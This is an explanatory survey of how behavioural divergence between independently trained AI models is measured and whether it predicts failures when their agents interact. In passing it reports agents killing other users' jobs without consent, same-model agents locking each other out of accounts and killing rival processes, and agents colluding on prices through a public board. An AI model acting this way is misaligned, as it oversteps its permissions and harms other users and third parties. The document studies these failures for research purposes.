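# Measuring behavioural divergence between independently trained AI models, and what it predicts about their interactions

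## What would it mean to predict an interaction failure from a difference between two models?

Behavioural divergence is how differently two AI models respond or act in the same situation. Researchers measure it mostly on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, by giving both models the same questions or tasks and comparing the results. This matters more now that models work as agents, programs that take actions on someone's behalf, because one person's agent increasingly interacts with another's. If the two come from different developers, nobody has trained them to deal with each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers also test their systems in isolation. It would therefore be useful to know whether measuring the divergence between two models before they interact can predict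 that the interaction will fail.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated researchers who each give an agent a queue of computing jobs to run overnight on a shared budget. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (the units of text by which AI companies meter use), but the budget is 100 million. Each agent starts with only its own researcher's request, though it can message the others and submit, shrink or kill jobs. Averaged over many such scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64%.

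In a smaller version of this case, two users have assistants from different developers. Paliskara and colleagues found differences that might matter here. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The experiment can't show whether this difference predicts that an Opus agent and a GPT agent will fail to share the budget, because its results are for one model at a time. Agents already did badly with copies of the same model (self-play), so a bad result between different models (cross-play) isn't by itself evidence that their differences caused it.

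### Behaviour and values

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually draws from those probabilities at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. A model's behaviour in a given situation is therefore a probability distribution over responses, written P(response | situation). For example, an agent might claim half the budget in seven runs out of ten and a third of it in the other three, a pattern that a single run can't show. The situation includes everything the model has in front of it, including instructions, tools and earlier messages, and two models can behave the same way in one situation but differently in another.

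Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, sampled each decision ten times for this reason. One of their games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Eight of their nine models defected essentially every time in the standard version, while GPT-4o, the oldest, mixed the two moves. Ten samples is still not many, because a model that cooperates a fifth of the time will show no cooperation in about one in nine sets of ten.

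"Values" is harder to define. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines AI values as normative considerations that a model states or demonstrates in its responses, and catalogues 3,307 of them from real conversations with Claude. But a catalogue doesn't show how a model chooses when two values conflict, which is where models are likely to differ. Some developers write a "constitution" for their models, and *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) describes such documents as specifying how a model should trade off helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty when they conflict. Below, "values" means stable tendencies in how a model makes trade-offs. An agent that regularly gives up a fifth of its user's jobs to save a stranger's urgent one has different values from an agent that gives up none. This definition involves no claim about inner experience, and it excludes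 tendencies that disappear when someone rewords the request.

### How independent are independently trained models?

Independently trained models come from separate training runs, usually at different companies. They are far from statistically independent, which would mean that knowing what one model does gives no information about what the other will do.

Models from different developers can behave alike partly because they learn from much of the same public web, including many of the same encyclopedias, forums and code. They also learn from each other. AI-written text ends up on the web and then in later training sets, and a developer can deliberately train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), which is likely to pass on some of the stronger model's habits. Developers also use similar methods, from the basic architecture to rewarding answers that human raters like. Kundu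 and colleagues cite findings that models from different companies are markedly similar in their creative output, errors, weakness to adversarial attacks and strategic choices.

The developer's name is only a rough guide to how much two models have in common. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activations of 23 downloadable models as they read the same texts, and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Pairs from the same family tended to score higher, but the lowest score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Potter and colleagues add that there is currently no direct metric for factors such as overlap in training data. Researchers therefore have to use models' behaviour or internal activity to estimate how independent they are.

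### How interactions fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are after and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but can't make their actions compatible. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of pulling to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. This is a clear link between a difference and a failure, but the experimenters had built in the difference and knew exactly which situation would expose it.

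Conflict, in their broad use of the word, arises when agents whose goals only partly overlap end up with one outcome when another would have left one party better off and nobody worse off. The budget case belongs here if both users lose work they could have saved by agreeing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another case, in which three agents were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. They locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. All three were the same model and the conflict came from their instructions, so a divergence score of zero would not have predicted it.

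Collusion is cooperation at a third party's expense. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite as strong evidence of algorithmic collusion. Anthropic saw something similar with Claude agents selling goods in a simulated market. Even after the experimenters removed every private channel, the agents used a public listings board to match prices to the penny.

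An interaction can also fail because both models make the same mistake. Suppose one assistant misreads the budget cap and the other, asked to check, misreads it in the same way. This can happen even when neither has a harmful goal and the two cooperate well. Such correlated errors make a second opinion less useful than it appears. Groups can also fail to use knowledge their members already have. Anthropic spread facts across groups of four agents so that the shared facts favoured the wrong option and the privately held ones favoured the right one. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other Claude models 17–36%, although a single agent holding all the facts was right nearly every time.

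Difference caused the failure in the road case, but similarity seems the more likely cause in the pricing and checking cases. Two agents that each try to get the whole budget are similar but incompatible. A large distance between two models therefore can't serve as a general warning, and a forecast has to specify which failure it predicts.

### Reliability, validity and prediction

We can easily confuse three questions we would want to ask about a score for how far apart two models are.

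A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when someone repeats it. For language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) extends this to prompts that are worded differently but mean the same thing. A measure is valid if it captures the disposition it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

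Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' answers stayed acceptably consistent when the researchers rephrased items or changed punctuation, but were much less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed. The researchers then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users. Scores on none of the questionnaires matched the behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models with worse questionnaire scores tended to show less bias in the tasks.

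*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, counts predictive validity as one part of validity. For interactions it deserves separate treatment, because a score can describe each model accurately and still fail to predict what happens between them. Even a perfect measure of how readily one agent takes budget isn't enough to predict how its partner will respond. The partner might give way, retaliate or never notice. A score can also predict failures without measuring what its name suggests. One labelled "value distance" might do so only because it happens to track which models are bad at arithmetic. That score would be fine for choosing a pair, but it would mislead anyone who tried to prevent failures by changing the models' values.

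### The ideal test

The ideal test starts by defining failure, before any of the models interact. In the budget experiment, runs in which agents killed other users' jobs without consent usually scored higher on total value than runs of the same scenario where this didn't happen. Whether those runs count as failures depends on whether the experimenters care about total value or about protecting each user's jobs.

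The next step is to score many pairs before they interact. Potter and colleagues came close to this by computing similarity separately from the interactions, then running all 276 pairings of their 23 models, including each model with itself. One of their games, divide-a-dollar, closely resembles the budget problem. In each of five rounds, both players demand a share of $1, and if the demands add up to more than $1, neither gets anything. Each pair has to play repeatedly because the outcome of an interaction is also a rate. Potter and colleagues collected at least four samples per pair and game.

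The last step is to test the forecast on outcomes that weren't used to build it. This is difficult with pairs because each model appears in many of them. Biologists who predict which proteins bind to each other face the same problem. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes their solution, which is to report results separately for test pairs with both members, one member or neither member in the training data. If five of 23 models are set aside, the remaining 18 form 153 pairs for fitting and for the easiest test. Another 90 pairs contain one familiar and one new model, and only 10 contain two new models. When *SPRINT* compared five protein methods this way, performance dropped at each step towards unfamiliar pairs. The 10 pairs are the ones that matter to someone whose agent is about to meet next month's release, but they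 are a small sample. It would also be wise to hold out whole model families, because a close relative in the training data could make a new model easier to predict.

A forecast of which AI models will fail together can look accurate when it has only learned that one particular model fails with everybody. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) found a similar problem in methods for predicting which drugs act on which proteins. Crude predictors that used only a protein's track record and ignored the drug performed about as well as sophisticated ones. On a test rebalanced so that each drug and each protein had roughly as many hits as misses, the crude predictors fell close to chance, and the sophisticated method tested also dropped sharply. Any serious test of a forecast for AI models therefore needs a baseline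 that predicts failure from one model's record alone.

### Reading the numbers

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, where one falls as the other rises, through 0 to 1, where both rise together. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it measures how consistently pairs of models with higher divergence scores also fail more often, regardless of how much more. It suits cases where failures stay rare over most of the divergence scale and then rise sharply, and a few outlying pairs distort it less.

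Variance explained, or R², is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. In a simple straight-line fit it is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation. A low p-value means only that chance alone would rarely produce a pattern at least as strong. As *Correlation Is Not Prediction* argues about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, a significant correlation doesn't establish that a measure is useful for prediction.

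Fitting makes all of this look better than it is. *Description, prediction and causation* recounts a simulation with 100 cases and 51 variables of pure noise. Using 50 of them to "predict" the last gave an R² of 0.60, when the true value was zero. Held-out testing guards against this by computing R² on cases the fit never touched:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is what happened, ŷ is the forecast and ȳ is the average outcome. A perfect forecast gets 1, and guessing the average every time gets 0. The result can be negative, which is why *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* warns against squaring a held-out correlation instead. Suppose a score forecasts failure rates of 10, 20 and 30% for three pairs, and the real rates are 50, 60 and 70%. The correlation is 1, but the held-out R² is −23. The score would still be good for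 choosing the safest pair, but bad for deciding whether any pair is safe enough.

Psychologists have run a version of the ideal test on people. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, in *Is romantic desire predictable?*, had single people complete more than a hundred measures of traits and preferences, then sent them on four-minute speed-dates. One can write each person's interest in a date as

y_ij = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij

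where m is the overall average, a_i is how keen person i tends to be on everyone, b_j is how much people in general like person j, and c_ij is whatever is special to those two. The forecasts captured 4–18% of the variance in the first tendency and 7–27% in the second. For the part special to the pair they captured nothing, whatever combination of measures the researchers tried.

For the two budget assistants, a_i and b_j would be each one's record of deadlock with partners in general. Forecasting these terms is useful because it can help a buyer decide which assistant to avoid. But each term can be forecast from one model's record without comparing the two, so the value of a divergence score lies in predicting c_ij.

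## How is the distance between two models' answers and actions calculated?

Two models can give the same answer in completely different words, so comparing their replies word by word wouldn't tell us much. Researchers usually pass each reply through an encoder, a separate neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train encoders to give similar numbers to texts with similar content. We can then treat the embeddings of two replies as points in space and measure the distance between them.

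### Distances between answers

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used this method on 32 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts once. The prompts came from 13 public benchmarks, including tests of maths, trivia, reading comprehension and programming. An encoder called Qwen3-Embedding-8B turned every response into 4,096 numbers. The distance between two models m and m′ is the average distance between their answers to the same prompt:

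D(m, m′) = (1/N) Σ ‖E_m[i] − E_m′[i]‖

N is the number of prompts, E_m[i] is the embedding of model m's answer to prompt i, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. If two models' answers to three prompts are 2, 3 and 40 units apart, D is 15, the same as if all three pairs were 15 units apart. Because D is an average, two assistants that agree on almost everything except how to divide a budget can still have a small D.

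The units mean nothing by themselves, but we can compare the distances between pairs. The closest pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, at about 6.8. The most isolated model was GPT-2, from 2019, with an average distance of about 88.5 from the others. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family. We'd expect about five if neighbours were random, so a model's family clearly matters.

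This formula compares answers to the same prompt. Qiao and colleagues also tried Gromov–Wasserstein, which ignores which prompt produced each answer. It measures the distances among each model's own answers, then matches one model's answers to the other's so that these distances agree as closely as possible. The score is the remaining mismatch. This is like laying one unlabelled map of towns over another and turning it until the towns line up.

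Under this measure, only 14 of the 32 models had a nearest neighbour in their own family, and some recent models were paired with models from other companies, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3.7-Max. The calculation takes so much compute that it used only 256 of the prompts. It can also miss opposite behaviour. If one assistant gives up budget for urgent jobs and refuses for trivial ones, while another does the reverse in the same words, their Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero, because the measure compares the two sets of answers without considering which prompt each answer came from.

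Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other encoders because the original was made by Qwen's developer and might distort the results for Qwen models. None of the three came from a company whose models they were comparing. The ordering of the 496 pairs barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original. Between 19 and 22 models had a nearest neighbour in their own family, depending on the encoder. GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B were the two outliers with all four encoders.

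### Are models becoming more alike?

Models in this set that were released later were closer on average to models from other families. The correlation between release date and average distance to other families was between −0.52 and −0.55, depending on the encoder, so release date accounts for a bit more than a quarter of the variation in that distance.

This trend is only descriptive, because release date stands in for everything that changed over the period, including training data, model size and training methods, and the study can't separate their effects. GPT-2 is both the oldest model and by far the most distant, and one such point can make a fitted line much steeper. Most of the prompts also have right answers, so as models improve at maths and trivia, more of them will give the same correct answer. That would shrink the distances even if the models' habits and values stayed as different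 as before. Unlike chance-adjusted agreement, embedding distance doesn't correct for shared accuracy.

Qiao and colleagues do prove one way that convergence could happen. If training pushes each model towards an ideal distribution of responses, the average difference between two models is at most the difference between their ideals, plus a term for how imperfectly each model has learned its own. This holds for any architecture, as long as training covered the kinds of prompts in the test. Two companies with similar ideals would therefore get similar models as their training improved. However, the researchers couldn't observe any of these quantities, so the proof offers a possible explanation of the trend but no evidence that this explanation is correct.

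Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, avoided the problem of right answers by using open-ended prompts. They took 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared only models from different providers that came out at around the same time. They measured the cosine distance between embeddings of the models' answers, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. When models were asked for original uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over the period. On 100 requests taken from real users, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance fell regardless of which model represented each family, but Patel and colleagues describe the trend as an association with release date, not an effect of time.

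Whether models appear to be growing more alike depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 downloadable models from five families using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, structure and style. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, as in the other two studies. But of the 21 measures that changed significantly, 14 showed models growing further apart. Matching responses sentence by sentence with the same encoder showed a 9.6% rise in distance. The largest increase, 169%, was in the difference between how models end their replies.

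Qiu and colleagues also asked people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses. Similarity between whole-response embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for sentence-by-sentence matching, and almost no relation to their ratings of similarity in form. The convergence in whole-response embeddings therefore seems to be mostly about general content. This gives little assurance that two agents would agree in the budget case, because they could write nearly the same message about sharing fairly but put different numbers in it.

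A small distance should also be compared with how much a single model's answers vary. Across 18 models, Qiu and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt were on average 0.10 apart when they came from the same model and 0.18 apart when they came from different models. Comparing a model with itself would therefore produce more than half of the distance found between models. The 32-model study collected one answer per prompt, so its distances include this random variation too.

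Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, make a related criticism of an earlier study that found strikingly similar answers across different models. That study treated a cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them were above 0.8. The earlier study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models repeat each other. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared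 time to a river.

### Similar texts, opposite actions

A bigger problem for predicting interactions is that two texts can have almost the same embedding but commit an agent to opposite actions. "I will release my share of the budget" and "I will not release my share of the budget" have the same topic and differ by one word, so an encoder trained to find texts on similar subjects is likely to place them close together.

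Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One test case changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the software approved the change. It caught none of the 56 changes of meaning in the test. Reversals are hard to detect this way because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it faithfully changes most of the sentence. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), an encoder scored a sentence's similarity to its negation at 0.94 and to a good paraphrase at 0.82.

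This is truer of some encoders than others. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the best two encoders separated them fairly well, scoring between 0.79 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the main encoder in the 32-model study, has done poorly on similar tests. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether it placed a statement closer to a consistent statement than to a contradictory one. When the contradictory statement used nearly the same words, the encoder was right 56% of the time. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tests whether encoders can find the program that correctly fulfils a request. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored a version with a deliberately inserted bug closer to the request than the correct program in 78% of cases. The typical gap between the scores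 was only 0.002, so the encoder barely distinguished working programs from broken ones.

Checking the map with other encoders doesn't solve this, because they could all have the same weakness. It would be safer to extract the decision from each reply, such as how much of the budget the agent claims, and compare those decisions directly.

### Distances between sequences of actions

Agents that use tools leave a record of their actions, which researchers can compare without an encoder. A common measure is edit distance, which is the number of actions one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose one agent lists the jobs, messages its partner and submits a job, while another lists the jobs and submits two. Replacing the message with a submission makes the sequences identical, so the distance is one edit divided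 by three actions, or 0.33.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) used edit distance to study what happens when a different model takes over partway through fixing a bug in real software. Gonuguntla recorded a run, rebuilt the state of the computer at a chosen point, and let either the same model or a different one continue from there. When a small Qwen model took over early from a larger one, the distance from the original run was 0.90, compared with 0.23 when the larger model continued its own work. The first action after that point differed from the original in 77% of these swaps and in 6% of the runs without a swap.

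In the opposite direction, the distance after a swap was 0.94, but when the small model continued its own work, its distance from its earlier run was 0.67. Random sampling was turned off, so this variation came from the software and hardware running the model. Without this same-model comparison, it would be impossible to tell whether a distance of 0.67 between two agents meant that they were very different or that one of them was hard to reproduce.

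### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Edit distance compares what two agents happened to do in particular runs. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities behind their actions. For agents A and B in the same situation, it is

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(a) ln[A(a)/B(a)]

where A(a) and B(a) are the probabilities that each agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all possible actions. The logarithm is positive for actions that A is more likely to take and negative for those that B is more likely to take. The formula averages it over what A actually does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

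Suppose the two agents can look at the job queue with either of two tools. A picks the first tool with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, so they pick the second with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. Then

KL(A‖B) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats

If the two models make ten such choices with the same probabilities each time, the divergences add up to about 2.3 nats. Since e^2.3 is about 10, a typical sequence of ten choices by A is about ten times as probable under A's probabilities as under B's.

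The divergence is zero only when the two agents have exactly the same probabilities. It depends on the direction, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. In this example, measuring from B to A instead gives 0.31 nats per step. The divergence from A to B is infinite if A sometimes does something that B never does.

KL divergence doesn't measure how much an action matters. Suppose A kills another user's job on 2% of its steps and B on 0.1%. A is twenty times as likely to do something seriously harmful, but the divergence is only about 0.04 nats per step. The harmless preference for one way of viewing the queue produced more than five times as much. Rare but destructive actions could therefore add little to a total that mostly reflects routine habits.

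The total divergence over a run is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that A reaches when it acts. The environment's randomness cancels out because it is the same for both agents. Measuring this directly requires running every agent and having every other agent score its runs, which for 100 agents means 100 sets of runs and 9,900 rounds of scoring.

### Scoring agents without running them

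*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate these divergences with less computation. The method uses a fixed collection of recorded runs, which can come from other agents. At each step of a recording, the model receives the history so far and assigns a probability to the action that came next, without taking any actions itself. The logarithms of these probabilities give the model's position on a map of agents.

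Some models assign lower probabilities to everything in the recordings, so Fujikawa and colleagues subtract each model's own average before comparing positions. If D is the resulting distance per step and T is the average number of steps in a run, the estimate of the KL divergence over the run is

KL ≈ (T/2) × D²

The formula works because, when two agents have nearly the same probabilities, the KL divergence is close to half the average squared difference between their log-probabilities. In the example of the two tools, leaving out the subtraction of averages for simplicity, the approximation is within about 5% of the true value for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.88. For 0.9 and 0.6, it gives 0.17 nats instead of the true 0.23, an error of about a quarter.

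Fujikawa and colleagues prove limits on the error, but these are useful only if the two agents have similar probabilities for every action in every situation that comes up, and the recorded runs resemble those the agents would produce themselves. The second condition is hard to meet for agents, since the swaps in Gonuguntla's experiment often led to new situations after a single action, and small mismatches add up over a long run.

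To test the method when these conditions don't hold, Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models on 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Every model scored every run, which gave a direct measurement of the divergence for all 28 pairs. The map's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.95 with these measurements, but were too high by a median factor of 7.5, and using more recorded runs didn't help. We can therefore use the map to judge which of two pairs is further apart, but not how large the divergence is.

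The recordings in this test came from the same eight models, which is a favourable case. With recordings from only two of them and a slightly different scoring method, the rank correlation was 0.88. The 28 pairs are all drawn from eight models, so they provide less evidence than 28 unrelated pairs would.

### What the map predicts

The researchers then placed 100 downloadable models on a map made from 500 recorded ALFWorld runs. They hid one model's success rate on tasks different from those in the recordings, predicted it from the success rates of the nearest models on the map, and repeated this for each model. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates, and the result of predicting from model size alone.

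| Tasks | Nearest models on the map | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text adventure games) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The map's predictions were very good on new tasks of the kind used to build it. They were weaker and less consistent on other tasks, and on the web tasks a model's size was a much better predictor. A different method of predicting from the same map raised the web result to 0.56, which was still below the result for size. Models closely related to the hidden model usually remained on the map, but they can't fully explain the good result in ALFWorld, where predicting from the average of a model's family gave a correlation of only 0.46.

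Models that were close on the map also acted alike when run. In ALFWorld, a model's edit distance to its five nearest neighbours on the map was 0.88 standard deviations lower than its distance to the remaining models. For the five models closest to it in size, the difference was 0.40. When the map neighbours had to come from other model families, the difference was still 0.60. Beyond about the 30th neighbour, however, models were no more similar than average. So the map is good for finding agents very similar to a given one, but much less informative about agents that are far apart, which may well include independently trained models from different companies.

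An agent's position also depends on the software around the model, which controls how much of the history the model receives and whether it writes a plan before acting. Two companies using the same model can therefore have agents that behave differently. Fujikawa and colleagues tested 12 software setups with 12 models, using recordings of airline customer service. Each added component shifted a model's position, and the sum of two components' separate shifts predicted their combined effect well. The predicted and actual shifts had a typical cosine similarity of 0.90, but only 0.63 in ALFWorld.

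The method requires the probability a model gives to an action chosen by someone else, and many commercial models are available only through interfaces that don't provide this. A person comparing two of these models could calculate embedding distances between their answers, but couldn't place either model on the map.

All of these predictions are about how an agent performs alone. The study didn't test interactions between agents, and in ALFWorld no other agent competes for objects or adapts its strategy. The divergence between A and B also compares how each would act in the same position, whereas in an interaction they are in different positions and respond to each other.

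One could build a map from recordings of agents sharing a budget, so that the histories included a partner's messages and moves. But the recordings would depend on who the partner was. If a new partner retaliated where the old one had given way, the agents would soon face situations missing from the recordings, and the map would have no information about what they'd do next.

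## Can one number say whether two agents are compatible?

Suppose two agents, A and B, have to share two machines for a night. One machine has a powerful graphics processor (GPU) and the other has a lot of memory. Each agent can have only one. The table shows how much each agent's user gains, with A's user first.

| Who gets what | Both users need the GPU | A's user needs the GPU, B's user needs the memory |
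|---|---|---|
| A gets the GPU machine, B the memory machine | 10, 2 | 10, 10 |
| A gets the memory machine, B the GPU machine | 2, 10 | 2, 2 |

The distance between two agents' values does not measure how much they conflict. When both users need the GPU, the agents value the machines identically, so the distance between their values is zero. Yet they are in conflict, because one user can gain 8 only if the other loses 8. When the users need different machines, A values the GPU machine at 10 and the memory machine at 2, while B has these values reversed. The straight-line distance between their values is about 11.3, but they are not in conflict. If each starts with the machine the other needs, they can swap and both gain 8.

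Identical values prevent conflict if they concern the same outcome. Two agents that both wanted the largest total gain for the two users would have no reason to fight in either column. But "get my user the GPU" refers to a different user for each agent, so the same instruction gives them opposite goals. A questionnaire about their values, or an embedding of their answers, could easily make the two agents look identical.

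### Compatibility of updates

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) takes the word "compatible" from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. The paper describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor will trust it in the cases where it fails.

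Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

C(old, new) = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85. If they are both right on 76 cases, C is 76/80, or 0.95. The new model has fixed nine of the old errors and introduced four new ones. If the two models' errors were independent, C would equal the new model's accuracy, which is 0.85. A score of 0.95 is therefore high for this model but unremarkable for one that is right 95% of the time.

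Bansal and colleagues tested whether new errors matter by having online workers inspect objects for defects with an AI assistant called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also get the right answer without Marvin, but this earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares.

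Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors. If the update made Marvin fail on kinds of object it had previously got right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved. Ordinary retraining can also produce low scores. A simple model for predicting hospital deaths improved clearly when trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, but C was only 0.40.

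This is good evidence that new errors can hurt a team, but the old and new models never interact. The harm comes from a person's outdated trust in the system, and a new error matters only if they would have trusted the system on that case. The score also requires a task with correct answers, and a negotiation over a budget may not have any.

C can even be misleading when one agent checks another's work. The checker's usefulness depends on how often it is right when the first agent is wrong. In the example above, the checker is right in nine of the 20 cases the first agent gets wrong, but the formula leaves out all 20. A model checking a perfect copy of itself would have a C of 1 and catch none of the copy's errors.

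### Distances between goals

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function specifies the goal by assigning a number to each step, based on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. Comparing two reward functions number by number is a poor way to tell whether they lead to the same behaviour. Changing the reward for each finished job from 1 to 10 leaves the behaviour the same, but changing it from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the behaviour, even though those numbers are much closer.

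Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores two kinds of difference that can't change the best behaviour. One is scale, as with the payments of 1 and 10. The other is potential shaping, which adds a reward of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and Φ is any function that gives a value to each situation. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, shaping could add a reward when a job enters the queue and subtract it when the job leaves. Over a long run, these changes cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting situation, so the best plan stays the same.

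EPIC removes the shaping by adjusting each reward with averages over random situations and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In one of the paper's examples, two reward functions on a small grid had a distance of 0.27, corresponding to a correlation of about 0.85. Both led the agent to take the same route when every move worked as intended. But one penalised falling off a cliff, so if the agent could slip, its best route stayed further from the edge. Someone who only watched agents on a grid where they couldn't slip would not have seen this difference.

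Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, which is how much reward an agent loses, by the standard of reward function A, if it follows the best plan for reward function B. The regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of A's rewards. K is at least 1 and is larger if the best plans often take steps that the comparison rarely covered. The regret therefore shrinks to zero as D does, but the bound is loose. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.9 and K is 1. The total discounted reward must then be between −10 and 10, so regret can't exceed 20. At a distance of 0.27 the bound is 43, which is no help. It becomes informative only when D is below 0.125.

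In a maze experiment, the distance itself was more useful than the bound. Agents trained on a learned reward function about 0.04 from the true one did nearly as well as agents trained on the true one, even after the researchers moved the maze's wall. Agents trained on a learned reward function at a distance of 0.57 did badly.

However, Gleave and colleagues also fooled EPIC with Mirage, a reward function that was correct everywhere except near a false goal behind the wall. Randomly acting agents rarely got there, so comparing Mirage with the correct reward function on their runs gave a distance of only 0.02, even though agents trained on Mirage did very badly. Mixing in an expert's runs raised the distance to 0.40. Fujikawa and colleagues' map of agents has the same weakness.

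*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a later family of distances with stronger guarantees. These distances also ignore how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action, as long as its average stays the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible plans in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Suppose plan 2 scores at least as high as plan 1 under reward function B. Switching from plan 1 to plan 2 then lowers the total reward under A by at most a constant times the distance times the full range of A's possible totals. For at least one such switch, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

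Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But a STARC distance applies to only one environment, and calculating it requires information about how that environment responds to actions. Gleave and colleagues explain that no lower limit on regret can hold for every environment, because if actions have no effect on what happens next, regret is always zero, however much the goals differ.

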